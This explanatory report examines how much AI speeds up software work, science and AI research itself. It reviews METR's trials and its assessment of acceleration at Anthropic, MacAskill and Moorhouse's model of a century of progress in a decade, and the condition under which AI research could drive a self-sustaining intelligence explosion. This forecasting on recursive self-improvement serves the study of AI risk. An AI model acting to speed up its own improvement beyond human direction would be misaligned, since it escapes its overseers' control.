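| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of a project to make the whole project ten times as fast. In 2025, Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to improve a piece of code for training its Gemini models. The code ran 23% faster, but training time fell by only 1%, which fits Amdahl's law if the code had taken up about 5% of the training time.

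The share in the formula is a share of the time that the work took *before* AI. Suppose the person with the 40-hour job keeps spending 20 hours a week on the part that AI has made ten times as fast. At the old speed, what she now does in a week would have taken 220 hours, 200 for that part and 20 for everything else. Calling this a 5.5-fold speed-up would overstate her gain, because she didn't do most of the extra work before AI, presumably because it wasn't worth the time. Her real gain is between 1.8 and 5.5, and many estimates of AI's benefits are closer to the upper figure because they start from the tasks people now choose to do with AI.

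### Time saved on a task

The best-known experiment on this question found that AI slowed software developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

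That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August of that year, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and by 4% for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero.

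METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind of task where AI helps most. Other developers refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Some who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any single task had taken. Randomized trials are the best way to measure time savings, but they have become harder to run as developers rely more on AI.

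METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analyzed work by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain, for the same reason that the 5.5-fold figure above is too high.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but gain little because the chart doesn't matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording.

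Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

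For growth, the change in these gains matters more than their size, because a constant gain raises research effort only once. Survey respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, a continuously compounded growth rate of 43% a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI developers have grown two- to threefold a year, or 69% to 110% on the same basis. The comparison is rough because most respondents worked elsewhere, but it suggests that hiring was still adding more to the supply of AI research labour than AI was.

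### More code and slightly more software

Companies keep records of their programmers' work, so economists can measure output over several years without relying on anyone's memory. The early evidence comes from randomized field experiments with tools that only suggested the next few lines of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three of these experiments, covering 4,867 developers, and found that access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%.

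Newer tools can write whole programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year, and chose to measure output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. Over the last year of the data, the average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

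The increase also includes the effects of other changes at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide changes by comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods are too strict because they attribute a rise in early 2026 to company-wide changes over time, when AI probably caused it. The gain grew with experience, from 1.5-fold after three months of use to nearly twofold after nine.

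The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Software reviewed most of the rest. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, although this measure would miss many kinds of defect. The company had also given its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

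*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same problem with review in data from 718 firms. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. Once firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced this loss through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

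| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but releases, the last stage, rose only 30%, a quarter as much on a logarithmic scale. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, so neither can easily replace the other.

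The people in this study chose to use AI, so other differences between them and the comparison group could affect the results. For autocomplete, the results can be checked against the randomized experiments. The study estimates that commits rose by about 40%, which is above the experiments' 26% but within their margin of error.

The gain shrank further when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in the three months after release had not increased in any of the stores. Either the extra applications are worse or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study doesn't cover software used inside companies, which may have improved more.

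### What AI developers report about their own research

AI may not affect AI researchers' work the way it affects the work of programmers outside the AI industry. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that AI developers publish about themselves. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI and Google say their staff use AI in nearly all technical work.

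These shares of AI-written code don't measure how much faster the work gets done. An 80% share could mean that staff write as much code as before and the total has grown fivefold, or that the total is unchanged and staff write a fifth of what they did. Even a fivefold increase in code could come with only a small increase in finished work, since the developers in Demirer and colleagues' data produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

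Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it covers research as well as code. It measures the share of the company's research and development that its Claude models lead, meaning they complete the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

By Amdahl's law, if the 26% used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast, provided the rest took as long as before. The actual effect could be smaller, since nobody may have done some of this work without AI. It could also be larger, because AI helps with the other 74%. The index depends on judgements about who led a piece of work, which Anthropic used its own models to make.

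AI systems have also produced some of their own research results. Chan and colleagues cite one case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In another, an automated system chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Outside reviewers judged that paper, which makes it better evidence than a company's own rating. But workshops accept much less ambitious work than the main conferences, and one accepted paper is not enough to estimate a rate of discovery. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

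### Discoveries in other sciences

Other sciences have no measure as convenient as a benchmark score, so the largest studies count papers. Hao and colleagues, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), examined papers published between 1980 and 2025. They found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%.

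This is a difference between two groups of people, so it isn't a speed-up. Productive scientists may be more likely to take up new tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before using any AI. Publishing more papers also doesn't necessarily mean producing more knowledge. Demirer and colleagues cite research showing that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

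A cleaner comparison is possible in biology. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The predictions were most useful for proteins whose shape nobody had worked out, so Hill and Stein compared these with proteins whose shape was already known. Bazzichi and colleagues report that basic research on the first group increased relative to the second. This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that biology as a whole sped up, because some biologists may have moved from the second group of proteins to the first.

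In the drug discovery studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review, the benefit of AI was largest for moderately novel drugs and for firms with enough expertise to reject AI's false leads. The gains come early in a long process. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, and says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a molecule worth testing further. Human trials began in 2021, and the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients appeared in a medical journal in 2025. If a drug normally takes twelve years to develop and AI cuts the first four years to one and a half, the whole process is only about 1.3 times as fast.

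Some of the largest claims come from materials science, and later reviews have cast doubt on them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it described as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published structures the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. This would have been some of the strongest evidence in the field, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

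Chip design has seen a similar dispute. Google reported in 2021 that its AI could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later tested a version of the method and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Google replied that they had not trained it properly. Even if Google is right, layout is only one step in designing a chip, and designing chips faster doesn't by itself fit more transistors onto them.

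Mathematical results are much easier to check. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this general kind dated from 1969 and needed 49, so the improvement was only 2%. Anyone can verify the new method by working through the algebra.

### Whether AI progress has sped up at Anthropic

No measure so far has settled whether technology is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to testing this. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August to October, interviewed its staff, and saw data on computing power and unreleased models.

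Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate of about two rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

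METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it considers that share very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the *increase*, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the measured factor of 1.9 instead of 2, AI alone would have made it 1.7 times as fast.

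That helps to reconcile METR's figure of about two with Anthropic's earlier report, in September, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's figure covers all causes combined, and its estimate for AI alone is slightly below two.

The newer estimate also includes more models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the estimate rose within a few weeks. Anthropic put the acceleration at at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Adding the unreleased models raised it to 1.9 times. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

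The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be consistent with a twofold acceleration of research. Under Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast doubles the speed of the whole. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If staff make up a third of research effort, as their share of spending suggests, and the supply of computing power stays the same, a 12-fold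 increase in staff work multiplies research effort by $12^{1/3}$, or about 2.3.

METR lists several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at everything else. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, though growth in Epoch AI's index had already sped up in April 2024. Automating more of the research could instead speed it up further. The measured acceleration had lasted only about a year by the time METR finished, so it had added roughly one extra year of progress at the old rate.

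The largest weakness is that nobody else can check the analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. In a response in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details would help other developers go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount is hard to state.

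The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, including its status under those rules.

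## Working through the estimate of a century of progress in a decade

Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require a tenfold speed-up across all of technology, far more than the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how AI could produce this speed-up. Their main case relies on AI research labour continuing to grow quickly after it has matched the work of the world's human researchers, but doesn't require AI to keep speeding up its own development.

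### From computing power to AI researchers

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025, effective computing power was growing more than tenfold a year. They assume that developers could use this gain to cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold each year. The computing power available for running trained models (inference) was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives an AI research population that grows 25-fold a year, compared with 4% for human researchers.

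The paper checks the tenfold figure against prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years. But prices also fall when suppliers accept lower profits, and "better" here means a higher score on one broad test of knowledge, which is a poor measure of research ability.

By the reasoning in a footnote to the paper, the AI population would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Shrinking a model by some factor usually lets developers shrink its training data by the same factor, so the computing power needed for training falls by the square of that factor. A tenfold gain in effective training power would therefore cut the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of only 3.2 ($\sqrt{10}$).

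Other assumptions probably make the 25-fold figure too low. It leaves out improvements made after the main stage of training, which Anthropic informally estimated at another threefold a year. It is also based on developers using every gain to run more copies, though they could instead run fewer but more capable ones.

The conservative case starts at parity, the point where AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. It assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing.

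| Input | Growth per year in early 2025 | Conservative case, per year | Conservative case, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | none | none |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Computing power for inference | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 25-fold | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Human researchers | 4% | 4% | 1.5-fold |

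This halves the continuous growth rate of AI research effort, from 322% to 161% a year. (Later in the same part of the paper, the authors give the ten-year total as ten billion, but the rates in their own table multiply to ten million.)

The case isn't conservative in assuming that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year after training runs have stopped growing. In a separate, moderate forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only a twofold improvement a year, even though training runs keep growing. They do argue that algorithms have plenty of room to improve, since by one rough estimate current models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

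### From AI researchers to technology

To convert research effort into progress, they use the idea production function with $\lambda = 0.75$ and, in this report's notation, $\phi = -1.4$:

$$g_A = a\,S^{0.75}A^{-2.4}$$

The return to research is 0.75/2.4, or 0.31, so research effort growing 4% a year gives 1.25% annual TFP growth, the estimate's normal rate. Both exponents come from Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy.

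Making progress ten times as fast immediately takes a 21.5-fold jump in research effort ($10^{1/0.75}$). Effort must then grow ten times as fast as before, at 40% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compound this once a year, which gives 29-fold growth over the decade and, with the initial jump, a total increase of about 620-fold. But effort that grows 4% a year rises 50-fold over a normal century, and the fast decade has to include all of that growth. This raises the total to about 1,100-fold, close to the rounded figure of 1,000 that they use later in the paper. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to rise about 2,700-fold over the decade, or 2.2-fold every year.

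The conservative case far exceeds any of these requirements. If AI effort multiplies by $m$ every year, the progress made in the first $T$ years after parity, measured in years at the normal rate, is

$$\frac{1}{0.03}\,\ln\!\left[1 + 0.03\,\frac{m^{0.75T}-1}{0.75\ln m}\right]$$

where 0.03 is 2.4 times the normal growth rate of 0.0125. They report that fivefold growth raises TFP about 50-fold in a decade, which is more than 300 years of normal progress. Updating the model once a year reproduces their result. With continuous change, which is more accurate when growth is this fast, TFP rises 33-fold, or about 280 years.

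The acceleration takes a while to build up. The first year after parity brings 1.9 years of progress, and the speed-up factor reaches 10 after a little over two years. The full century of progress is complete after five and a half years.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the conservative case and changes one assumption in each row. Where $\lambda$ changes, $\phi$ also changes to keep normal growth at 1.25%. The rows where AI can do only some research tasks assume that AI does those tasks from the start and without limit, that every task is essential, and that human researchers move to the remaining tasks.

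| Assumption | Years of normal progress in the decade after parity |
|---|---|
| Conservative case, AI effort growing 5-fold a year | 280 |
| AI effort growing 25-fold a year | 660 |
| AI effort growing 3-fold a year | 165 |
| AI effort growing 2-fold a year | 81 |
| AI effort growing 1.5-fold a year | 36 |
| AI effort matches human effort, then grows no faster than it | 15 |
| More duplication, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 218 |
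| Much more duplication, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 86 |
| AI can do 99% of research tasks | 83 |
| AI can do 90% of research tasks | 36 |
| AI can do half of research tasks | 15 |

Nearly all of the estimated progress comes from growth in AI research effort after parity, since doubling the research workforce and then letting it grow normally gives only 15 years of progress in the first decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress would still fit into the decade if AI effort grew about half as fast as in their conservative case. Halving the continuous growth rate gives 103 years, just enough to support their claim.

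If algorithms stopped improving at parity, the twofold growth in computing power would still provide 81 years of progress. With the lower estimate of how quickly models get cheaper to run, AI effort would grow 3.2-fold a year and provide about 175 years of progress. AI growth would therefore have to be much slower to overturn the estimate.

Partial automation is a far bigger problem for the estimate. If people had to do the remaining work at their present speed, AI would have to do about 99.5% of research tasks to fit a century of progress into the decade. Even a system that could do 90% of every researcher's job would leave progress well short of a century's worth. The conservative case avoids this problem by assuming that AI can replace researchers completely.

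If parity comes later, the decade starts later but contains the same amount of progress. But the timing matters a great deal for forecasts about fixed dates. If parity comes in five years, the next ten years contain about 86 years of progress, while if it comes in eight, they contain only about 16. If parity takes a long time to arrive, chips and algorithms could also be improving more slowly by then.

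Growth in the number of AI systems isn't enough to predict when AI will reach parity with human researchers. If AI supplied a thousandth of human research effort today, 25-fold annual growth would bring parity in just over two years. But a million copies of a model that can't choose a good research question can't do the work of a scientist who can. The original version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* called parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming years", while the current web version allows a decade or two.

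### How the inputs have held up

The estimate for inference computing power has held, with the total computing power of AI chips still growing at least 2.5-fold a year. These chips are also used for training and experiments, so the computing power used to run AI researchers could grow faster or slower than the total.

Growth in training computing power looks less secure, because it depends partly on training runs getting longer, which can't continue indefinitely. This weakens the 25-fold figure more than the conservative case, which needs no growth in training runs.

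Threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is still a reasonable middle estimate. Anson Ho's 2026 guess of tenfold growth includes post-training. MacAskill and Moorhouse's separate figures for pre-training and post-training imply a similar combined growth of ninefold.

The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is harder to confirm because developers publish prices, not costs. Reasoning models add to the difficulty because they write out long chains of intermediate steps, so one task can take many times more computing power even as the price per token falls. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this and count longer reasoning as a gain in quality. That is fair if the longer reasoning makes each AI researcher better, but the number of AI researchers then grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

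They were too cautious about task length. They used METR's early estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and expected AI to complete month-long tasks three to six years later, between 2028 and 2031. Since 2024, the doubling time has been three to four months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured in early 2026. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches a month in 2027, although METR's tests can't yet confirm that AI can complete tasks that long.

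At Anthropic, AI research may already be close to parity as the paper defines it. With $\lambda = 0.75$, doubling research effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and METR's estimates imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is loose because METR considers AI's share of the acceleration very uncertain and $\lambda$ is an economy-wide figure. AI research is also unusually easy for AI to help with. The estimate requires parity across research as a whole, and there is no comparable evidence for drug development or materials science.

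### Whether more copies mean more ideas

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their value for $\lambda$ on human researchers, who differ in training, interests and temperament. That value could be too high for AI, because copies of one model have all learned from the same data and might keep proposing the same experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is probably too low. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication in human research to a fall in average ability as the number of researchers grows, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of a model don't get less able as their number grows, so $\lambda$ for AI could be closer to 1.

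That deals with differences in ability but not with similarity of ideas. Still, the table shows that the estimate falls below a century only if duplication is severe enough to lower $\lambda$ to about 0.27, where ten times as many researchers produce less than twice as much.

The estimate depends more on the shape of the curve relating research effort to growth than on the exponent. In a footnote, the paper considers an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort. This is because researchers first divide up the work that many can do at once, and then mostly wait for experiments that have to happen in order. The function matches the paper's main model for small changes in effort, but a ten-million-fold increase makes growth only 13 times as fast. The paper accepts that the case for a century of progress in a decade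 is then no longer clear.

This version of the estimate is weaker than suggested, because the factor of 13 applies only at the end of the decade. The average is about 7, which gives 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Including this tendency, with the same exponent as before, cuts the total to under 40 years. Historical data can't show which curve is right, because research effort has never risen by anything like a factor of ten million.

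### Growth rates from different starting points

The paper's most quoted comparison is that AI research effort grows more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. The ratio falls to about 82 if continuous growth rates are used. Fast growth from a tiny base also adds little until the base is large. The paper's calculation accounts for this by starting when AI research effort equals human research effort and assuming that AI has no effect on technology before then.

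Another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's claims does depend on the choice of rates, and holds only with annual percentages. They write that even if AI progress became 100 times slower, total research labour would still grow far faster than it used to. Dividing a 2,400% annual increase by 100 leaves 24%, well above the 4% for human researchers. But dividing the continuous rate of 322% by 100 leaves 3.2%, which is below the continuous human rate of 3.9%.

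Forethought, the research group that published the paper, says business as usual would require current trends to "effectively grind to a halt". That may be true, but the continuous growth rate of AI effort only has to fall to about a quarter of its early-2025 level to rule out a century of progress in a decade.

The comparison also counts yearly improvements in AI researchers' hardware and software but assumes that human researchers' tools never improve. Human scientists also benefit from faster computers and from AI. Correcting for this changes the result only slightly. If better tools made each human researcher 20% more productive every year, AI effort growing fivefold a year would still grow about fourfold a year relative to human effort.

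### Instruments, trials and waiting

Research also needs laboratories and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when an advisory committee of the US drug regulator met almost a month after the final trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, and better reasoning about vaccines would not have shortened that notice period.

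Their numerical answer is to split research effort into thinking, $C$, and physical labour and equipment, $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

The exponent of 0.7 reflects US data showing that pay makes up about 70% of research spending. If equipment doesn't grow at all, thinking must increase more to have the same effect, so the paper's requirement rises from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If growth is smooth and continuous, the requirement is about 80,000-fold, or threefold a year. Fivefold growth a year would still give about 170 years of progress in the decade.

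This formula allows thinking to replace equipment without limit. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking, with the same laboratories, would have the same effect as an 80,000-fold increase in all research. That is hard to believe for drug trials or particle physics. If some experiments are essential, the rows for partial automation are a better guide.

The authors reply that AI systems could devote the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could move from desk work into laboratories, and robots could later take over the laboratory work. They also argue that progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. They concede that this last argument is limited, because a sector that becomes very productive can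 shrink as a share of the economy if people don't buy much more of what it makes.

AlphaFold is their main example of AI replacing slow experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and they estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match one year of its output. But nobody would have paid for most of that laboratory work, so the figure greatly overstates how far AlphaFold has advanced biology. The example still shows that AI can remove an experimental bottleneck altogether, which the partial-automation rows don't allow for.

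### Amodei's argument from the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei also estimates a speedup of about ten times, for biology and medicine, but he starts from what holds research back. He assumes "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. *Machines of Loving Grace* rejects both the view that such systems would transform the world almost at once and the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little.

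Amodei asks how much one more unit of intelligence would add to output, as economists do for labour or land in a factory or on a farm. The answer depends on how fast cells grow and experiments run, how much data exists, how unpredictable the system is, what laws and people allow, and what physics permits. Intelligence can work around some of these limits, for example by designing better experiments, but this usually takes time.

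He thinks biology has high returns to intelligence because a few major discoveries, such as new ways to edit or measure cells, make much of the other progress possible. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see how to use them. The AI he envisions would be a "virtual biologist" that plans and directs laboratory work as well as analysing data.

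Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both imply a speed-up of at least 100 times, so he must be objecting to how soon that speed-up could happen rather than to its size. Similarly, the model above produces less than two years of progress in the first year after parity.

Amodei's factor of ten is a judgement, not the result of an equation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to imagine about a million AI systems, a little smarter than the best humans and perhaps 100 times faster, that then stay at that level for five to ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI probably will help build better AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

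We can apply MacAskill and Moorhouse's model to that fixed population. A million systems working 100 times as fast as people would do the work of 100 million researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers today. Spread across all of science, they would raise research effort 11-fold and make progress six times as fast at first. If AI effort did not grow further, the first decade would bring about 35 years of progress. Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years is more plausible for biology alone, provided that experiments could keep up, because the same systems would increase a single field's research effort by a much larger factor.

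## Testing whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

In their main estimate, MacAskill and Moorhouse take the growth of AI research effort as given. But better AI could speed up the research that produces the next generation of AI, so research effort might grow faster and faster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

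### The condition

Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model does more of the research, which leads to better algorithms. To see whether this loop speeds up over time, we can trace the effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, $A$, through one cycle.

Suppose capability rises by $v$% as a result, and each 1% of extra capability adds $u$% to research effort. Effort is then $uv$% higher. In the idea production function, $\dot A = a\,S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$, this raises the yearly gain in efficiency by $\lambda uv$%. The higher efficiency also changes the yearly gain directly, by $\phi$%. The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by $A$, so it rises only if the gain has increased by more than 1%:

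$$\phi + \lambda u v > 1$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, we can rearrange this as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times u \times v > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration when human staff and computing power are held fixed. It is based on the product of three quantities, which are the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

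The table shows what happens above and below 1. It assumes that $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0$, so the return to research is 1, and that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 7.6 months, about the recent pace.

| Product of the three terms | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 months | 23 months | 92 months | 30 years |
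| 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | 5.8 months | 2.5 months | 0.6 months | 2.5 years |

With a product of 1.4, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after 31 months. With a product of 0.6, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last.

A product below 1 can still make progress much faster if human staff and experiments keep growing. The long-run growth rate is then $1/(1-P)$ times what it would be without the loop, where $P$ is the product. A product of 0.5 doubles the growth rate and a product of 0.9 raises it tenfold. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

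### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three terms and calculate how large the third must be. They use a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They base the response of capability on the finding that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when training computing power increases by a factor of 2.72, and they assume that better algorithms would have the same effect as more computing power.

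The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The record score has been rising about 14 points a year, so AI would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold every year to meet this threshold. The result doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the index. If Epoch AI gave twice as many points for the same improvement, $v$ would double and $u$ would halve.

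### The 9% estimate

No study has measured how much an extra point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no productivity gain at the start of this period, because studies at the time had not clearly found one. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4.

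With these values, the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6. A product of 1 would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over those 16 points.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also pair an answer about one model with the score of another. If staff supply only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which would reduce the product to about 0.2.

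The return to research could also be well above 1. The next table changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress.

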